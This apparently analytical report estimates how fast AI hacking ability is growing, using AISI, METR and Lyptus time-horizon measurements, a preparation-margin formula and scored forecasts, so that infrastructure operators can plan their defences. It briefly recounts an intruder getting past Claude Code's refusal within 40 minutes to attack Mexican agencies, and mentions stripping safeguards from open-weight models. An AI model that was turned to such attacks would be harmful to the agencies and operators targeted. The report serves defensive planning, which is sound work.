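# AI capability news and the time left to prepare security and infrastructure

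## Background: what sets the time available to prepare

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software can also find its weak points, and during 2026 they became much better at both. Companies announced new models within weeks of one another, word of some models leaked early, and hackers used AI in attacks on governments and businesses. Governments told operators of water, power, finance and public computer systems to prepare faster. In June 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

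Whether months are enough to prepare depends on the job. A water utility may need only weeks to cut off a remote login, but years to replace the computers that run its pumps. Three questions follow. Is AI progress really speeding up, or does it only look that way because the news comes in bunches? How do observers estimate the pace, and how reliable are their estimates? What can an operator do in months when its plans assumed years?

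### Flaws in software and how they get fixed

Suppose a company has sold the same front-door lock to a million households, and a sharp tap on the upper edge opens it. That weakness is a vulnerability. A hammer with instructions on where to hit is an exploit, which is a working method of abusing the weakness. The patch is a replacement part that the company sends to its customers, and each door stays easy to open until somebody fits the part. The weakness is a zero-day as long as the company doesn't know about it, and during that time no replacement part exists.

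Software flaws are easier to exploit widely than flaws in locks, because an attacker can copy an exploit effortlessly and try it on a million computers from another continent. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles reports of software flaws, explains in *Vulnerability* that these weaknesses can come from bad settings, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as programming mistakes.

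In the best case, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer, the developer releases a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it. But releasing the patch also makes the flaw public, so attackers can target unpatched machines while their owners work through thousands of updates. Installation is the slow step, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Hospitals and utilities often cannot take a system offline to update it, and some systems go unpatched for years. The delays are worst in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations in which only 15% patched their OT monthly or more often. Nearly half named a shortage of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and nearly half named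 the fear of downtime.

Some flaws, known as "forever days", never get fixed. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three causes: the maker has stopped supporting the product, the maker no longer exists, or the operator decides never to install the patch. The third may be more common in operational technology and safety-critical systems than in office computing, and it can be reasonable where other protections are adequate. Faster patching doesn't help equipment that is out of support. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to replace such technology or bring it back into support.

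CERT/CC found several definitions of "zero-day" in use. One writer may mean a flaw the maker doesn't know about, and another a flaw the maker knows about but hasn't yet fixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the first, narrower definition. That definition is more useful for planning, because no one can speed up a patch before work on it has started.

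### Frontier models, open-weight models and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model may lose that status within a year. Customers usually use a frontier model over the internet through its developer's service, which lets the developer watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up those powers. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. No one can recall the copies. Open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda that more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries helped draw up.

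Either kind of model can serve as the core of an AI agent, which is a model set up to use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. An agent testing a network might scan it, read the results, try a password, fail, and look for another way in. Definitions of "agent" differ in how much human involvement they allow, which matters when someone calls an attack autonomous. Bengio and colleagues write of "little to no human oversight", while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) refers to "relatively little human intervention during execution".

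### The preparation margin

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what is coming and can get ready. She pointed out that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. It often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. Keeping a dangerous ability out of everybody's hands for good would therefore need ever more intrusive controls, which would work less and less well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper, had already argued for more attention to adaptation alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do.

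A buffer of nine months is generous for one job and useless for another, so an operator has to set the job against it. The preparation margin does this with a subtraction:

**M = (F + D + A) − P**

- F is the number of months until a frontier model has the ability in question.
- D is the number of months from then until attackers can get a model with that ability.
- A is the number of months attackers take to turn access into working attacks.
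- P is the number of months the operator needs to put a particular protection in place.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A frontier model has just acquired some hacking ability, so F = 0. Attackers will get a comparable model in six months (D = 6) and need three more to make use of it (A = 3), so a water utility has nine months to prepare. Its margin would be +7 months for isolating its remote access, which takes two months, and −15 months for replacing its control equipment, which takes 24.

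| Protection | P | M when D = 6 | M when D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate remote access | 2 months | +7 | +1 |
| Replace control equipment | 24 months | −15 | −21 |

The attackers' date does not depend on when the utility starts, so each month of delay takes a month off the margin. A utility with a margin of +7 months has time for a budget meeting. A utility at −15 months should have started more than a year ago, so it needs a quicker interim measure while the replacement goes ahead. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners recommended limiting outside connections and isolating systems that do not need them as the first practical action, and dealing with outdated equipment as the third.

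The case in the right-hand column of the table has already happened. D is zero whenever attackers can misuse a frontier model directly, through the same service that everyone else pays for. In 2025 and 2026 one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Claude Code at first refused to scout the targets, but 40 minutes later the intruder had got round the refusal and was running live attacks, so A for that step was under an hour. The intruder still directed every stage, so by most definitions this was not an autonomous attack.

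Even when a developer keeps a model closed, there are several ways around the restriction, and D depends on the fastest. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of when to release AI systems, lists independent development, theft, leakage, access through intermediaries, releases by foreign or rival developers, and distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Commey assumes each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, so the chances add up. Two independent routes that would each take a year on average together give attackers a model in six months on average. An estimate of D based only on open-weight models will tend to be too long.

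Commey also supplies a version of the margin for people who distrust single numbers, as they should. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a model first and releases it to everyone after a time τ. The defenders get a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate μ and attackers succeed at an average rate λ, the probability of that is

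μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With a six-month window and Commey's assumed baseline for attackers, which averages about 1.05 years, a protection that takes two months on average has about an 84% chance of arriving in time. One that takes 24 months on average has about an 18% chance. The second figure is too high, because the constant-rate assumption gives a two-year project a better than one-in-five chance of finishing within six months, which is unrealistic for work such as replacing pump controllers.

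The same paper identifies a weakness in the simple formula, which treats D and P as independent. Withholding a model lengthens D for attackers who have no other way to get it, but it can also lengthen P for defenders who would have used the model to find and fix their own flaws. If well-funded attackers get substitutes sooner than small utilities do, the restriction delays the utilities more than the attackers. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because open release also arms the many casual attackers who would never have found a substitute.

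Other objections concern the formula's inputs. Toner warns that somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case F and D would both fall to zero and the buffer would be gone. CSIS says that most AI-assisted attacks so far are old methods done faster and cheaper, and that defenders who focus on AI-made zero-days risk preparing for the wrong attacks. For an old method, F, D and A are all zero, so M equals −P, and the operator is late by however long the basic repairs take. The CSIS objection seems right, and it is a reason to calculate the margin separately for each ability and each protection, because a single figure for "AI risk" would hide the work that is already overdue.

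### Four kinds of news

Press coverage of AI and security tends to lump together test results, product releases, leaks and attacks, even though they provide evidence about different terms of the margin. None of them helps an operator estimate P, which it can determine only from its own equipment, contracts and staff.

A test result is evidence about F only for the ability tested, because it shows that at least one model has that ability. IAPS reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack built by the British government's AI Security Institute. It failed to complete a separate simulation of an OT environment. These results show that F had reached zero for the first kind of attack, but give no evidence that it had for the second.

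A product release is evidence about D, and the terms of the release matter more than the date. General release through a paid service brings D close to zero for anyone who can get past the safeguards, though the developer can still close accounts. Publishing the weights brings D to zero permanently. Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to a limited group of organisations, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Limited access gives defenders a lead until attackers get something comparable, and there is some evidence that defenders use it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that, within six months, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

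Headlines may use "leak" for two very different events. If a document about an unreleased model leaks, outsiders learn something about F, usually less reliably than from a test, but attackers get nothing they can run. If the model's weights leak, D drops to zero for anyone who has a copy.

An attack is evidence about both A and D, because it shows that somebody had access to a model and managed to use it. How much an operator can learn from an attack depends on how much detail is reported. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted. A has therefore run out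 for some attackers, but a utility cannot tell from the warning which of its protections to speed up. The FBI called the campaigns "SI-enabled", for "super intelligence", because an executive order of the Trump administration prescribes that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase is not evidence that the hackers had a stronger model than anyone else.

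## The UK government's measurements of how fast AI hacking ability grows

A single test can show that a model has a certain hacking ability today. An operator planning a two-year project also needs a rate of progress to estimate when models will gain abilities they still lack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, publishes estimates of how many months the best models take to double their time horizon on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task.

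A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often take it to mean that a model can work unattended for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the method for software engineering in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and AISI applied it to hacking.

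### How AISI builds a time horizon

AISI starts with a collection of tasks it calls its narrow cyber suite, described in its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Each task gives a model a self-contained target with a weakness that the model has to find and exploit. Some tasks call for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Others involve breaking into websites. The longest would take a human expert about 12 hours.

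To estimate how long each task takes a human, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. METR, which describes its own timings in more detail, hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one slow expert distorts less than an ordinary average. For attempts of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each task, unlike an employee who already knows the system.

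Next, AISI runs the models on the tasks and records how often they succeed. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the limit fixed so that it can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026.

The success rates have to become a single number. METR does this by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve for a given model as

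**ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)**

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's general ability, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. For the 80% horizon, which AISI uses for its headline results, the odds are four to one and log₂(t) = (α − ln 4)/β. In METR's 2025 paper the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

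AISI's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, which would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. If METR's β also held for AISI's tasks, which is only an assumption, the same model would complete half of 80-minute tasks and about one in six eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon can therefore understate what a patient attacker could do, because an attacker who loses nothing by failing might accept succeeding one time in six.

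Retrying helps less than it would if success were random on every task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third. Retrying helps only with the remaining third, where the result varied between attempts.

Finally, AISI plots the horizons of the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to them. If T is the doubling time and H₀ is the horizon at the start, the horizon after m months is

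**H = H₀ × 2^(m/T)**

AISI fits its trend line only to the leading models, so a mediocre release does not change it. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and says it is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

### From eight months to 4.7, and then above the line

AISI's first estimate, from November 2025, was that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models, describes the growth behind this estimate. The tasks that models could complete half the time went from taking a human under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Experts estimated all the human times in that analysis. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so it already thought the doubling time might be shorter.

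In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the two earlier trend lines. In May AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

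Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at the end of September 2025. By May 2026, less than eight months later, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is nearly five doublings, which should have taken about 23 months at 4.7 months each. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, but even if the best model had a horizon of one hour, reaching eight hours should still have taken about 14 months.

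The two estimates in the first revision, from eight months to 4.7, cover different periods. Only the earlier one includes the slow growth of 2023 and most of 2024, so the revision does not show that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The choice of success rate does not explain the difference, because AISI had found eight months at both 50% and 80%. The better timings may explain some of it. If there was an acceleration, it began around the end of 2024, and AISI did not have enough data to see it until a year later.

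AISI does not seem to have published a newer doubling time. In July 2026 it compared an open-weight model with closed ones on 70 of the narrow tasks, with the same token limit and five attempts at each, but this comparison needed only success rates.

### What a shorter doubling time does to a plan

If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) over 12 months, and an n-fold increase takes T × log₂(n) months. The table applies these formulas to AISI's two estimates of T and to METR's most recent one, 3.6 months. The last column shows the result for the utility that needs 24 months to replace its pump controllers, assuming that an attack on them is equivalent to a 40-hour task, which is a working week for one expert. As before, attackers get access six months after the frontier (D = 6) and need three more months to use it (A = 3). F is the number of months in the third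 column.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | From one-hour to 40-hour tasks | Margin for a 24-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 43 months | +28 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 25 months | +10 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 19 months | +4 months |

The utility's margin falls from more than two years in the first row to four months in the last, about the length of a slow procurement, even though nothing at the utility changes. If an operator reviews its threat assessment once a year, models would be handling tasks nearly three times as long by the next review at the slowest rate, and ten times as long at the fastest.

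By AISI's measurements, models became able to complete one-hour hacking tasks with 50% reliability around the middle of 2025. They would reach 40-hour tasks in early 2029 at the slowest growth rate, in the summer of 2027 at the middle one, and in early 2027 at the fastest. These dates are not forecasts of an attack, because nobody has shown that breaking into a water system corresponds to 40 hours on AISI's scale. The correct number for a badly protected plant may be far lower.

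### Measurements from other groups

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured hacking ability separately, using 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Over the whole period, the horizon at 50% reliability rose from 30 seconds to about three hours, or about eight and a half doublings. More than four of those came in the two years after the start of 2024, so the earlier ones took roughly 14 months each. Lyptus used one method and one set of tasks throughout, so this is better evidence of acceleration than AISI's two successive estimates.

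When Lyptus raised the token limit from two million to ten million, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain equals ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated, and anyone willing to pay for the extra tokens could have it immediately. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is close to the lower budget. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where models attempt longer attacks, and it thinks performance would keep rising beyond that.

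*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a rough research note from July of that year, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and to models from the previous five years. It estimated a doubling time of about five months, nearly twice as fast as Lyptus's long-run figure for a similar period. It also estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of success on six-minute tasks, while AISI put their horizon at over an hour. Comparing Lyptus's 9.8 months with the note's five could therefore suggest a dramatic acceleration that came entirely from the choice of tasks. A horizon means little unless the test is named, and only comparisons within one series are worth much.

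Growth has also sped up in METR's series, which covers software engineering, machine learning and some security work. METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. AISI used METR's data to recalculate the doubling time since late 2024 at 80% reliability, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and four months with it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for software and research tasks.

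The same update reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for choices such as which research direction to take, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

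The results of much hacking are easy to check, since an attacker finds out within seconds whether an exploit worked. Staying unnoticed in a network for weeks probably depends more on judgement, and so does knowing what a treatment plant will do when a certain valve closes. If so, a doubling time measured on short tasks with instant feedback is a better guide to AI's progress at break-ins than at sabotaging physical equipment.

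The agreement among AISI, Lyptus and METR partly confirms their results, because they used different tasks and different experts. But all three used METR's method and tested many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect every series.

### Few models and uncertain human times

AISI fits its trend to a small number of models because only a few have led the field since late 2024. To test how much this matters, it left out one model at a time and refitted the curve. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single release produced the result. Planners can tolerate that spread, because going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks takes 22 months at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. The eight-month figure is a much bigger problem for an operator who still relies on it, because it gives 43 months.

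Refitting the trend without some models cannot reveal an error in the human times, because such an error affects every model in the fit. AISI acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower than those it timed, and that it has only a few measured times for its longest tasks. It still uses measured times because it regards them as more objective than other ways of grading difficulty. Measured times were also scarce at METR (2026), which had them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it enlarged its collection in January 2026. METR noted that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

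ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much such errors could affect the results. The original analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores the people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up and its slope stays the same.

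The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated level, but operators need the level too, because they need to know when models will reach a given ability. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is about 1.2 doublings, so at 4.7 months per doubling it moves that date by nearly six months either way. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the error would then grow with task length and change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

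Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, also question the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30, but it rose more or less steadily outside that range. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

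Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and they did not study AISI's tasks. But Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes is in the middle of the flat stretch. If hacking tasks have a similar stretch, the leading models were crossing it during the period AISI used to estimate its 4.7-month doubling time, and some of the measured growth took little improvement in ability. The objection is weaker for the results of spring 2026, when models were solving tasks of eight hours or more.

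### When the tests run out of hard tasks

To find the point where a model's success rate drops to 80%, a tester needs tasks on which the model fails. AISI has too few of these, and its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the token limit and the sixth every time without it. The results therefore give only a lower bound on the length of task these models can complete 80% of the time.

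AISI calculated its error bars by resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon for each sample. The upper ends of the bars are very high for the two newest models because they had almost no failures to limit the estimates. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits the number of tokens the models can use, since their success rates are too high without that limit.

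The token limit probably distorts the trend as well as the individual horizons. AISI reports that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A fixed limit therefore holds back the newest models most, so measured growth is slower than it would be for someone who pays for more tokens. AISI says the limit keeps horizons measurable and comparable over time. That is a fair reason to use it, but operators have reason to treat the horizons as low estimates of what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

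METR's tests also neared the limit of what they could measure in the same months. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap that would take over a year to cover if the horizon doubled every four months. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that she did not take the specific number literally. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

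Together, the series are good evidence that growth sped up around 2024. Lyptus and METR both found a faster pace in the later part of their data, and AISI's estimates also point to one. A second acceleration in the spring of 2026 is harder to establish. The jump was real, since these two models completed tasks that earlier models had failed, but AISI had run out of tasks that could measure its size. METR's November update is the best evidence because METR had added much longer tasks by then. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is a little shorter than the roughly four months AISI calculated from the older data, but a difference that small could come from the new mix of tasks.

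### Targets that do not fight back

No one defended the systems in these tests. The narrow tasks are self-contained puzzles. The two cyber ranges AISI was using in May 2026 simulate small networks without active defences, and the model starts with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how models would do against defended systems in the real world. In a related dispute about ordinary office and research work, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' internal data show far shorter horizons than the benchmarks do.

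Defences also change which success rate matters. On an undefended target, a failed attempt only uses up tokens, so even a low success rate is useful to the attacker. On a network with working alarms, one clumsy attempt may alert the staff and end the operation, so the attacker would want a model that almost never makes mistakes. No one has a good measure of performance at that level of reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon because calculating it would require many more tasks, including very short ones. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower success rates, but on its figures the 80% horizon is only a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

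Even so, the range results were a warning for operators of physical equipment. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete the OT simulation, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in three of ten attempts. F for that simulated attack fell to zero within weeks, and no new model was launched, so an operator watching only for product announcements would have missed the change.

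AISI has responded to the criticism about undefended targets by starting to build harder ranges and add active defences to them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026 two OpenAI models beat the hardest range AISI had built.

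## How forecasts of AI progress and AI attacks have turned out

Unlike AISI, many people have made predictions of AI progress with numbers and dates, and by the autumn of 2026 there was enough evidence to score many of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

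Todd, a writer on AI, also scored his own forecasts. The table shows some of these and some from a panel he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and annualised revenue is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
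| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's two test-score forecasts were higher than most, but still far too low. He says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and then the new trend continued. He also misjudged low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that fails nearly every question may be closer to passing than it looks.

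The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

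The scoring is biased toward finding forecasts too slow. Todd published it in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies, for example, may still prove too high. But this bias cannot explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%. Anyone who underrated the pace after 2024 would also be wrong on several rows at once, so the five misses are not independent.

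Combined AI revenue can also grow faster without any one company's growth speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth climbs towards ten times a year even if both companies keep growing at the same rates. Combined revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised eight in early 2026.

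### A panel overtaken before its survey closed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

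The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at the same success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours by mid-2030 means doubling about every 34 months. Medians of separate questions don't have to agree, and some experts may have expected a slowdown. Still, an operator who plans around 2030 is assuming much slower progress than the same experts forecast for 2026.

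Forecasters expect a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence, to be decades away. The survey defined this as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it happens, the median expert date was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047. These forecasts are of little use for security planning, since a model can be good at breaking into networks long before it meets that definition.

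A stated range makes a forecast easier to judge. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. At the time, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. By early March the figure was about 12, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, so for a while nobody could have determined whether a model had reached 24.

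### Why some expect the pace itself to rise

AI companies use AI to develop new models. If a better model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of the reasoning models released in late 2024. That acceleration could have come from a single invention rather than a feedback loop, which would keep increasing the pace.

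Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled a company's overall rate of progress. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods of using it. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.

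Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery R depends on labour L and experimental computing power C as

**R = √(L × C)**

If labour and computing power are weighted equally, tripling the pace of research with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first and the faster pace gets harder to keep up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. The estimate is very uncertain, as she says, and it depends heavily on the equal weighting.

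The loop could stop because each discovery takes more work than the last. The human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour just to hold the doubled pace. Progress speeds up further only if AI's contribution grows faster than discoveries get harder.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt to measure this effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

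METR's main public measure was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgement by METR's staff, not a statistical interval.

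METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. METR also listed reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, including that progress might have been unusually slow during the comparison period. That possibility deserves some weight because the period began months before the first reasoning models.

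Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters most for a forecast, but outsiders must largely take it on trust. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

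Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

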